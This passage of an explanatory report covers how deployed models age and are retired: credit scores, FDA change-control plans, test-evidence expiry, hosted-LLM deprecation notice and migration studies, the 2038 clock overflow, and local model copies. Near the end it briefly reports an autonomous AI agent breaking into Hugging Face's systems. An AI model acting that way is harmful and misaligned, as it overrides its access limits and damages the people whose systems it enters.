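FICO Score 10T is further behind. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical data for it on 1 July 2026 so that lenders could compare it with the old score (Nunes, 2026, *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file*). Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* still lists FICO Score 10T as unavailable for the loans the company buys, and the model from the 1990s is still in use eight years after the law.

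Classic FICO can stay useful for a long time partly because a score of 700 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of default. Lenders work out that probability from their own records and can revise it every year without changing the model. These revisions correct for changes in default rates, but they can't improve the ranking of two borrowers whose rent records would have distinguished them. Relying on lenders' records also slows replacement, since lenders have decades of experience with what a 700 means on the old scale and very little with the new ones.

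### How regulators treat a fixed medical model

Regulators usually assess a particular version of a medical model. An FDA clearance has no expiry date, so a hospital can use a locked model for ten years on the basis of its original tests. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may never look like either.

To make a device easier to keep up to date, its manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission. Under the agency's 2025 guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

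For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to recalibrate it every year on recent patients from at least five hospitals, and to release the new version only if its sensitivity is still at least 80%. The maker would normally need a new submission to offer the alert for children, because that changes the use the FDA authorised.

The plan permits the manufacturer to update the model but does not require it to. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on the plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. European Union law requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and document the results.

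### Test evidence with expiry conditions

Several researchers want test evidence to include the conditions under which it stops being valid. Mirto and colleagues ask for a statement of which changes invalidate a result, which warning signs count, and how much testing must follow. They found that only 14 of 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

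*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records, for each test result, the exact system tested, the conditions, an owner, a review date and the events that would call the result into question. The response to such an event can be a note in the register, a review by a person or a new test, depending on the size of the change and how much the result relies on the changed part.

The insurer could have written such a record in November 2025, when it tested its assistant on 4,000 car and home claims:

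| Condition | Response | When it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| A state changes its write-off rules | Update the prompt and have adjusters check 200 claims from that state | March 2026 |
| The insurer takes on a new kind of policy | Adjusters handle these claims until a new test is complete | June 2026 |
| The share of claims going to any of the three destinations moves by 5 percentage points in a month | The claims manager reviews a sample | Possibly never |
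| Someone changes the prompt or the snapshot | Repeat the test | At the latest, on the move to a new snapshot |
| Twelve months pass | Repeat the test on recent claims | November 2026 |

The first two conditions would have caught the problems that produced no error message. Both depend on someone comparing the record with events, so the record needs a named owner. The last condition is for changes that nobody thought to list.

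*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how aviation's long-standing certification rules define which changes require a new validation. The applicant has to prove that a change is harmless. The paper argues that AI governance documents should likewise state the events that end their validity, a maximum interval between reviews and the person responsible. It finds none that currently do so in full.

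Expiry conditions are harder to apply to a hosted model because the customer may not learn that it has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined how long fairness audits of such models stay valid. Providers disclosed changes only on their websites, if at all, so an auditor who looked only at the model's responses could not notice them. A condition such as "repeat the test when the model changes" therefore needs either a way to learn of changes or a short fixed interval for retesting.

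### The risks of frequent updates

Retraining models often is an obvious way to deal with this ageing, but each new version can introduce faults of its own, and the evidence for this is fairly strong.

A successful model can distort the data used to train its successor. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with certain vital signs would develop sepsis without early treatment. A hospital installs an alert, staff treat these patients early, and only 20 fall ill. A model retrained on the new records would estimate their risk at 20%. If it alerts staff only when the risk is above 25%, it stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them early, and 40 fall ill again.

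The same effect makes monitoring misleading, because every case the staff prevented looks like a false alert. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* adds that the effect also harms other models. Sepsis often comes before death, so a model that helps prevent sepsis also distorts the records someone might use to train a model that predicts death. The hospital could keep clean data by leaving some patients without predictions, but that would withhold a useful warning from them.

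Updating also risks catastrophic forgetting, and Guan and colleagues warn that this could make a medical model lose its ability to recognise rare conditions or particular groups of patients. These losses are easy to miss because a condition that affects one patient in a thousand barely affects the average score.

Using only recent data also often means training on less data. In the suicide study, models trained only on the latest year did worse on that year's patients than models trained on all the years together, and their performance declined faster. A hospital that drops older records from the training data at each update could pay for retraining and get a weaker model.

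Finally, a new version changes the answers that staff have learned to expect. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a different answer 25.5% of the time when asked the same radiology exam questions several months later. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a doctor who relied on the first answers couldn't tell whether it was.

These objections are strongest against automatic retraining on a calendar. They have much less force against monitoring, or against small corrections that leave the weights alone. If only the outcome rate has changed, staff can correct the predicted risks with arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correction is:

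new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk at 30%, or odds of 0.429. If prevalence has fallen from 10% (odds of 0.111) to 2% (odds of 0.0204), the corrected odds are 0.079, or a risk of about 7%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it can't erase anything the model has learned.

New kinds of input call for a new test before anyone retrains the model, because it may already handle them. Retraining is hardest to avoid when the relation between input and answer has changed, though a supplied rule may be enough if the change is as simple as the insurer's write-off threshold. Recalibration would do little for the sepsis replica whose AUC had fallen to 0.525, because it can't restore a model's ability to rank patients. A hospital with a model in that state has to retrain it or switch it off.

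## Vendor retirement of hosted models

The vendor of a hosted model decides when to retire it, and may withdraw a version that still works well for a customer. A hospital that runs its own model can choose when to retrain it or switch it off.

### From notice to shutdown

Deprecation changes little technically. The vendor publishes a shutdown date, recommends a replacement and emails customers who use the model. Some sellers also close the model to new customers. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before shutdown. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that existing customers may lose access to a deprecated model after 15 days without using it. A company that runs one report a month could therefore lose the model well before the published date.

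Each request names a model, and the vendor's software sends it to machines that hold that model's weights. After shutdown the software finds no such machines and returns an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists this error as code 404, "not found". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, returns code 410, "gone". Programs that check a model's status on Azure have to account for two meanings of "deprecated". Microsoft's documentation uses the word for a model that still works, but in the status data that programs read, it means the model no longer works.

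Google increasingly redirects requests for retired models instead of refusing them. Since 1 December 2026 it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged that model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google warned that some software might still need changes because the newer model does not accept some of the old settings. Microsoft also moves its standard customers to a newer model unless they opt out. If they do, their software stops working on the shutdown date. In March 2026 Microsoft moved users of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1.

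Redirecting requests to a replacement model prevents an outage, but a customer who pinned an exact version gets an untested one under the old name. If the vendor had redirected the insurer's requests in October, claims would have kept moving without an error, but the insurer's test on 4,000 past claims would no longer have applied to the model in use.

Customers can't save a copy of a hosted model before it is retired, because the vendor keeps the weights secret so that rivals can't sell the same service. They can save their prompts, test cases and the answers they received, but saved answers don't help with a new claim, and people don't always save them. In October 2026, for example, someone asked on OpenAI's community forum for archived answers from an old version of GPT-3.5.

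### Fine-tuned versions

Some customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. The vendor keeps the result on its own machines. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned version stops working on the same day as the model it came from.

The customer still has the training examples and could in principle use them to fine-tune a newer model, but OpenAI is ending that option. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) gives 6 January 2027 as the end of the retraining period. After that, the customer has to get the same behaviour from a prompt, or fine-tune another company's model or a downloaded one.

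Microsoft lets customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Azure use their versions until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own customers lose access to theirs. AWS lets customers keep using a fine-tuned version of a deprecated model until shutdown, but doesn't let them start new training on it.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI's minimum notice depends on the class of model. Kim lists six months for generally available models (finished ones meant for production), three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model. It also publishes a date, one year after release, before which it will not retire the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice. The company gave about that much for the two notices it issued in the first half of 2025, but its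 notice periods since then have ranged from 60 to 114 days.

Google publishes the earliest possible retirement date for a finished model and sets the actual date later. Microsoft sets the retirement date 18 months ahead when it releases a model. AWS has separate rules for older models, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees them at least a year on Bedrock.

| Seller | Minimum notice for a finished model | Other terms |
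|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Exceptions for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No shutdown in the first year |
| Google | An earliest date instead of a notice period | Two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | Date set at release; no extensions; faster withdrawal for security problems |
| AWS, models added before 7 September 2026 | Six months | Price may rise after the first three months |
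| AWS, models added since then | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | OpenAI's own terms apply to GPT-6.1 Sol |

Google's retirement dates have been the least dependable. On 18 September 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated two of them, and four weeks later it began redirecting their requests. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, from its release on 13 August until Google started sending its requests to a successor on 8 October. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October and is due to start sending that model's requests to a successor on 15 December.

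The same model can also have different retirement dates at different sellers. Anthropic stopped answering requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but AWS plans to offer it until 8 April 2027. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. A customer therefore has to follow the dates of the company it pays, which may not be the company that trained the model.

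### Three OpenAI shutdowns

Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI shut down seventeen model names on 23 October 2026, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1. Kim counts 184 days' notice, which meets the six-month minimum. In an email that a forum member copied into a thread called *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI told customers that it was withdrawing a set of older models that year to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

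The next shutdown, on 11 December, covers GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026). GPT-5 will then be about 16 months old. Some customers have found OpenAI's notices hard to interpret. One asked on the forum whether the deprecation of GPT-5 mini applied to a single snapshot or the whole family.

The third shutdown, on 14 January 2027, has drawn the most complaints about its notice period. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it on 14 October, 92 days ahead, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. The announcement lists only dated snapshots, but most website plugins use aliases, and OpenAI's model pages don't show which snapshot each alias points to. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text, but it reasons before answering by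 default, which can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older plugins. The last weeks for switching include Christmas and New Year.

OpenAI has not explained why it gave three months' notice when its stated minimum is six months for general models like these and three for specialised variants. A forum complaint from 30 October about the missing notice had received no reply by mid-November. OpenAI's terms allow exceptions for safety or compliance, but OpenAI did not invoke one. Saving capacity or simplifying the range would explain why it wants to retire the models, but not why it couldn't wait until April. Developers also had about three months to leave an earlier GPT-4o alias that OpenAI withdrew in February 2026, according to VentureBeat. Customers therefore can't safely plan around the six-month minimum.

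### How Kim measured migrations

Kim's September 2026 study is the first large measurement of how developers respond to these deadlines. It uses commits from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved change with a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages that combined a retired model's name with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". After removing duplicates and copied projects, Kim had 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and 2026.

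Kim then matched the commits to 46 official withdrawals by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted only if its message named the withdrawn model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim discarded automated updates and commits that moved a project onto the withdrawn model, which made up a third of the candidates. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models the vendors had already shut down.

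Two researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. The others mostly updated documentation or lists of models, or mentioned the model's name for an unrelated reason. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raises the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82% (range 79 to 84%).

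In an example with round numbers, 72 of 100 commits come after shutdown and 28 before. If 70% of the later commits and 40% of the earlier ones are genuine moves, there are about 50 genuine late moves and 11 genuine early ones, so the correction raises the late share from 72% to 82%.

The typical change came 39 days after shutdown. Among the late changes, only 9% came within a week and 27% within a month.

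### Whether longer notice helps

After the correction, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The table gives uncorrected shares for some individual withdrawals.

| Withdrawn model or service | Notice in days | Changes after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
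| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim's more cautious estimate implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by about 61%. If 89% of changes are late, doubling the notice would lower that share to about 76%, and doubling it again would lower it to about 55%.

Longer notice plausibly reduces lateness, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Across 13 withdrawals, the correlation between notice and lateness was only moderate (−0.53) and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Notice length also varies mostly between vendors, so the estimate can't separate its effect from other differences between their customers. The best result comes from a single case, the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants. Developers had to rewrite their programs to leave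 it, so they had more reason to start early.

The case of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that developers respond differently to a shutdown date that can move. Google postponed the model's shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. From February to July, developers made 23 to 29 changes a week to move off the model, with no rush before or after either date. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, the number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier weekly level.

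### The size of the job

In 94% of cases developers had to edit the program's source code, because they had written the model's name directly into it. In the other 6%, they changed only settings or documentation. The 94% figure probably overstates how common the problem is in software generally, because a company that keeps the name in a setting on its own server can change it without leaving a trace on GitHub.

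Most changes were small. Kim sorted the applications by how they used the model and measured the typical (median) change for each type:

| Type of application | Share of projects | Files changed | Lines added | Changed after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
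| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The last row is based on only 62 commits. Even so, the table suggests that the work involved was not the main reason for delay, since developers were late with six-line changes about as often as with much larger ones. Many probably didn't know about the deadline. Kim found several who learned of a shutdown from the resulting error, and notes that a warning email doesn't reach the developers when the account belongs to a contractor.

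A few projects had an abstraction layer, software that sits between an application and several vendors' models and makes switching easier. These projects needed smaller changes but made them hardly any earlier, since 70% were still late. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests, so most developers probably replaced the model without measuring what else had changed.

### Silent failures and repeated lateness

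The 14 silent failures among the 180 genuine moves came from code meant to handle errors gracefully. Some applications turned the vendor's error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a demonstration mode. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project found that its AI analysis had been failing for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down.

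Kim found 85 projects that had been through two or more withdrawals. In these projects, 73% of changes were late at the first withdrawal and 73% at later ones, though with so few projects the true change in lateness could be as much as 13 percentage points in either direction. Developers made repairs faster at later withdrawals, in 22 days instead of 45. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to a different vendor.

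The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Emergency repairs therefore make up roughly a third of all genuine moves, well below the 82% that were late. The late group also includes developers who stopped using a model in time but deleted its name months later.

The study covers only public code with informative commit messages. It misses private company software, which may be better or worse maintained, and abandoned projects that nobody repaired. GitHub's search also limits the number of results, so the data for the busiest months are incomplete. The October 2026 shutdown came too late for Kim to include in the timing results.

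### Why vendors retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. To answer requests quickly, a vendor has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive processors, even when no requests arrive. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight processors, and the vendor runs six copies to serve several regions at all hours. At $2 an hour per processor, this costs about $840,000 a year even if nobody uses the model. The vendor could serve far more customers by running newer models on the same processors. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

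Each extra model also needs support staff, tests and safety monitoring. OpenAI justified removing GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app partly by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said that retiring models lets it focus on those that most people use.

Safety is a weaker general reason for retiring models, although it can be decisive for a particular one. Newer versions may have better safeguards, and a vendor that finds a serious flaw may need to act at once, so Microsoft reserves the right to withdraw a model in an emergency. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's reputation for flattering its users, some of whom became attached to it. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers for eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT, so it evidently didn't consider the model too dangerous to offer.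 Anthropic lists new safety risks among the downsides of retirement, along with the loss to researchers who are comparing models over time.

### The case for longer support

Kim argues that vendors could give longer notice at little cost, because so few customers leave after a shutdown. But if customers stay anyway, a vendor also loses little by giving short notice, and each extra month ties up processors. Customers may also waste the extra time, as many did with OpenAI's six months. Kim also proposes putting a deprecation warning in the model's responses, where the application itself would receive it. This would cost vendors much less than longer support and would reach developers who missed the email.

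Protests have sometimes delayed a model's retirement. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, 15 days later (OpenAI, 2026).

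Some customers would rather pay more than lose access to a model. In the forum thread *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest*, one developer offered to do so. AWS already sells access to its older models for at least three more months, at a price each model's developer sets. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $30 per million of output, double the $3 and $15 Anthropic originally charged.

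The problem is that fewer and fewer customers share the fixed cost. In the example above, 100 customers would each have to pay $8,400 a year to cover the processors, but five would each have to pay $168,000. Charging more also doesn't increase the supply of processors when they are scarce. Microsoft refuses all extensions, and AWS's rules for newer models no longer include a paid period, though a customer may still make a private arrangement with the developer.

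Preserving the weights without serving them costs far less, because a stored file doesn't occupy processors. Anthropic has committed to long-term preservation and hopes to make past models available again. It also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts. In a pilot described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more guidance for users who valued a particular model. According to a secondary summary, OwnYourAI's *Pioneering Responsible AI Model Retirement*, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to users after its official retirement in January 2026. But a business can't use a preserved model until someone runs it again, and Anthropic has set no date for that. The main beneficiaries are more likely to be researchers, or a court examining an old decision.

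Others ask vendors to publish the weights. In the forum thread *GPT4o*, a user who had built an application around the model's long-term memory of their conversations wanted a permanent snapshot and eventually an open release. Publishing the weights would let customers keep using a model after the vendor retires it. But it would give competitors a detailed look at the vendor's work and let anyone remove the model's safeguards. The vendor also could not switch the model off if someone later discovered a serious flaw. Most small businesses that use GPT-4o mini through a website plugin have neither the machines nor the staff to run a model themselves.

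## Copies that cannot be updated or withdrawn

When a vendor retires a hosted model, its customers have to switch to another. People who run a downloaded model, or own a machine with a model inside it, have no such deadline, but often nobody can send them corrections. Engineers already face this problem with ordinary equipment, much of which stores time in a format that runs out in January 2038.

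### How the count runs out

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. This is called Unix time, after the operating system that introduced it. Programs in the language C keep the number in a type called time_t, which for decades usually had 32 bits (binary digits). One bit holds the sign, so the largest possible number is 2^31 − 1:

2,147,483,647 seconds = 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds

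A signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count overflows into the sign bit and becomes −2,147,483,648, which the computer interprets as 13 December 1901.

Counting time in whole seconds was a sensible choice, as the two-digit year had been. In *Forward to the Past*, Umbelino (2026), a security researcher at Bitsight, recounts that an early version of Unix counted sixtieths of a second, which would have filled 32 bits in under two and a half years. Counting whole seconds extended that to 68 years.

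Programs that handle future dates fail before 2038, because they go wrong as soon as a date they calculate passes the limit. In May 2006 several web servers running software called AOLserver mysteriously hung at the same moment. Two add-on packages had set its time limits for connections to one billion seconds, about 32 years, which presumably meant "never". *aolserver y2038 and bad maxidlemaxopen configuration examples* (2006) traces the failure to a subtraction:

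2,147,483,647 − 1,000,000,000 = 1,147,483,647

The clock reached that number early on 13 May 2006 (UTC). From then on, every new time limit wrapped round to a date in the past. Owners fixed the problem by choosing a shorter limit, such as an hour.

Each wrap moves a date back by 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years. A program with this fault that approved a 15-year loan today would date the last payment to October 1905. In 2023 the developers of Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, already knew of calendars that failed on future events.

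### Why a simple fault is hard to repair

Storing the time in 64 bits solves the problem for about 292 billion years. An easier fix, similar to windowing, keeps the 32 bits but reads the sign bit as part of the number. That works until 2106 but cannot represent dates before 1970.

Switching to 64-bit times is difficult because separately written programs pass times to one another and have to agree on how many bytes each item takes. Suppose a shared library gives a program a file's date in four bytes, followed by the file's size in four more. After the repair the date takes eight bytes. An old program still reads the size from the fifth byte onward, where on most machines it now gets the upper half of the date. That half is zero for any date from 1970 to early 2106, so the program treats the file as empty and reports no error.

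A library and every program that uses it therefore have to change together. Debian's developers could do this because they have the source code of nearly everything they distribute. In *Fixing the year 2038 problem*, Wookey (2023) found that 6,429 of 35,960 packages (18%) mention time_t. Debian's May 2023 proposal, *64-bit time_t transition for 32-bit archs*, estimated that about 500 libraries would need the change and 4,900 to 6,200 packages would need rebuilding.

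By February 2024 the number of libraries had passed 1,200. Langasek (2024) explains in *64-bit time_t transition in progress* that the checking tool could not analyse many of them, and that studying each one by hand would have taken far more work than including it. The developers gave the changed libraries new names so that an old program could not load a new library by mistake. Langasek believed it was the largest change of its kind in Debian's history. The new names also affected people whose computers never had the fault, because Debian uses the same package names for all types of machine.

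Debian did not change the size of the date on i386, its version for older Intel-style PCs. People now use i386 mainly to run old programs that nobody can rebuild, including some commercial products whose source code was never public. The change would have broken these programs at once, but without it they can run until 2038. Debian 13 has no installer or kernel (the core of the operating system) for i386, and Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* recommends that owners of i386 machines reinstall with the 64-bit version or retire the hardware.

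Stored files caused similar trouble. Debian dropped three commands that list past logins because the files they read cannot store dates after 2038, and the format's maintainers didn't want to change it. Wookey also warned that the transition repairs only the interface between programs. A program that copies the time into its own 32-bit number will still fail.

### Equipment that nobody updates

Debian's repair helps only machines whose owners install it. Wookey notes that cars, televisions and building controllers mostly use other versions of Linux, and that much of the equipment that will be running in 2038 is already in place. Umbelino adds that manufacturers still favour 32-bit chips for such equipment because they are cheap and well proven.

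Bitsight has tried to count the affected machines that anyone can see from the internet:

| Group | Number seen | Probably affected |
|---|---|---|
| Time servers that reveal their operating system | about 200,000 | almost 60% |
| Web servers running Apache on Debian | about 900,000 | about 76,000 |
| Devices with the Boa web server | about 500,000 | most |
| Fuel-tank gauges | 5,000 to 10,000 | most |

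Boa is a small program that gives routers, cameras and printers a settings page. Its developers last maintained it in 2005, but half a million devices still depend on it, which means they run software that has had no official fixes for 21 years. The developers wrote in their 1999 statement about the year 2000 that 2038 was the date to worry about.

Replacing a tank gauge requires a permit, tank downtime, a specialist and an inspection. Umbelino roughly estimates that replacing 50,000 of them would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion and take three to six years.

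These counts could be too low or too high. They miss devices that aren't connected to the internet, which may be the majority. But they may also include devices that would work correctly, because a 32-bit operating system is only a sign of the fault, and a device that only measures the time between two events can get the right answer even if its clock wraps around between them. The projections for embedded chips before 2000 were far too high. Umbelino has tested real equipment and, according to SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*, confirmed the fault in cars, routers, printers, alarms and smart televisions. Nobody knows how often the fault would do more than show the wrong date.

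### A security weakness before 2038

Umbelino and Trey Darley, a specialist in security standards, founded the Epochalypse Project to draw attention to the 2038 fault. They argue that it is already a security weakness, because someone who can falsify the time a device receives can make it fail today. The same applies to a similar counter that runs out on 7 February 2036, found in older versions of the system computers use to synchronise their clocks.

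Calling the fault a vulnerability changes how organisations handle it. An ordinary bug can wait on a developer's list for years, but a vulnerability gets a public identification number and usually a severity score, which customers use to decide what to repair first. Dover Fueling Solutions, which makes tank gauges, confirmed that its ProGauge products had the fault and released updates, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA publicised.

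Owners still have to install such updates, and some manufacturers never produce them. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, tested the software of 566 router and camera models against 54 publicly known attacks. Even with the newest software installed, 181 models were open to an attack their makers had not acknowledged. More than 1.04 million such devices were visible on the internet.

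Tay and colleagues listed 15 Netgear products affected or reportedly affected by one weakness from 2017. Netgear repaired one and declined to repair six because it no longer supported them. An owner of one of the others could have read the company's notice and wrongly concluded there was nothing to do.

### Old open-weight models in use

A downloaded AI model is easier to replace than a tank gauge, because the owner can just get another file. But the publisher cannot update or withdraw copies already in use. It can post a new version or a warning, which each owner has to find.

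Many popular models are old. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, studied its traffic from January to August 2026. According to The AI Wire's summary, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most-downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen are dated 2022. Some of the thirteen are probably older, since Hugging Face did not record publication dates before March 2022.

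The most popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so that software can search documents by meaning. Meta's text generators Llama 3.1 and 3.2 came out in 2024 and had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, according to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025).

Download counts show that developers still choose old models, but not how many old copies are in use. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, explains that the site counts requests for certain files, including those from automated systems. A program that fetches the model at every restart can add thousands to the count, while a copy that someone downloaded once in 2022 and has used every day since adds nothing more.

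Age matters less for some of these models than for others. Only one of the ten most-downloaded models in Friedman's list, from July 2026, was a text generator. A model that compares sentences doesn't need to know current tax law, though it may handle a new product name or a new disease badly. Such a model turns each text into a list of numbers, and lists from two different models can't be compared. A company that replaced its model would therefore have to process all its stored documents again, perhaps ten million of them, before its search worked.

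### Models inside cars, scanners and factories

Manufacturers build other models into equipment that lasts much longer than most software. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, hospitals often use a scanner for ten years or more, and Umbelino notes that industrial control systems are meant to work for decades.

Companies generally promise updates for less time than devices stay in use. Google promises seven years of updates for its recent Pixel phones. Microsoft provides ten years of support for the long-term edition of Windows it sells for specialised equipment, so a factory machine that runs it for 25 years would spend at least 15 without support. Both promises cover the operating system, and a manufacturer that adds its own AI model decides whether to keep improving it, except where the law sets a minimum.

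Suppose a car from 2022 reads speed-limit signs with a camera and a model trained on photographs taken up to 2020. If a country introduces a new sign design in 2030, the car may misread the new signs for as long as it is driven. The model has no shutdown date, and the dashboard still shows the driver a speed.

Models in factories can also be hard to correct because the machines that run them may be offline. For example, a bottling plant might use a camera to find cracked jars and keep it off the internet, which is good protection against attack. If the plant switches to a supplier whose glass is slightly tinted, the camera may start to make mistakes. Staff will notice within an hour if it rejects good jars, but if it misses cracks, the first sign may be a complaint from a shop. The camera's manufacturer can't measure the problem or send a correction over a network.

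An AI model's weights contain no clock, so the 2038 wrap of 32-bit clocks does not affect them directly, but the software around them may still pass on a wrong date. If a medical device calculates age from a 32-bit clock, after the wrap it will give a patient born in 1970 an age of −69. A person would reject that number, but unless the manufacturer has added a check, the model will accept it and return a risk score, much as PathLAN did with its wrong ages.

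### One stops and the other carries on

A hosted model usually stops working all at once on a published date, while a local copy keeps producing answers whether or not they are still correct.

| | Hosted model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| What ends its use | The vendor's shutdown | The owner's decision, or broken hardware |
| First sign of trouble | Failed requests, unless the vendor redirects them | Often none |
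| How a correction arrives | The vendor changes or withdraws the model for every customer | Each owner has to hear of it and install it |
| Repeating an old result | Impossible after shutdown | Possible with the same weights and software |

Suppose the invented insurer handles 200 claims a day. If its hosted model shuts down and moving to a new one takes three days, 600 claims wait for an adjuster. The delay is expensive and embarrassing, but each claim still gets a proper decision. If the insurer instead runs a local copy that has come to misroute 2% of claims, it misroutes four a day, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days, and nobody knows which ones.

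Visible failure is therefore less harmful for claims, but it would be more harmful in a car. A model that detects pedestrians slightly less well than it did when new is far better than none, so switching it off on a fixed date would make the car more dangerous. A sensible compromise for such equipment is a review date that triggers a warning and leaves the model running. The warning needs a correct clock, and the clocks in some of this equipment will stop keeping correct time in 2038.

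### What a local copy protects

Reproducing old work is the strongest reason to keep a copy. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers on language technology, and checked a sample by hand. They found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these relied on at least one deprecated version and 34.3% on at least one that the vendor had shut down. For 1,348 of the papers, every closed model they used from these vendors had been shut down.

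The 71.6% is less serious than it sounds, because a deprecated model still works. Many papers also name only a family such as "GPT-4", and the researchers gave those the dates of the whole family. Only 14% of mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot, so most of the experiments could not be reliably repeated even before the shutdown. But the 34.3% has probably risen since June, because in October OpenAI shut down versions of GPT-4, the most used closed model, which appeared in 6,513 papers. GPT-4o, which appeared in 6,502, is due to follow in January.

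Another 22,883 papers used open-weight models, though some papers are in both groups. Anyone who has kept the weights can in principle run those experiments again. They usually can't rebuild the model, because most developers keep the training data private.

Control is another reason to run a local copy. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and when the company's staff tried to analyse the captured code, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked the work. The staff finished it with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Other organisations with legitimate but unusual tasks may want a local copy for the same reason.

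The owner of a local copy also doesn't have to switch models on a provider's schedule. They can replace the model when work is slow, after proper testing, and return to the old version the same day if the new one performs badly.

### What a local copy costs

The owner of a copy has to do everything a vendor does for a hosted model, including buying processors and watching for security flaws in the software that runs the weights. Updating that software can slightly change the model's answers, but not updating it leaves the flaws in place. Debian faced a similar choice with i386 and kept old programs usable, accepting that they will eventually get the date wrong.

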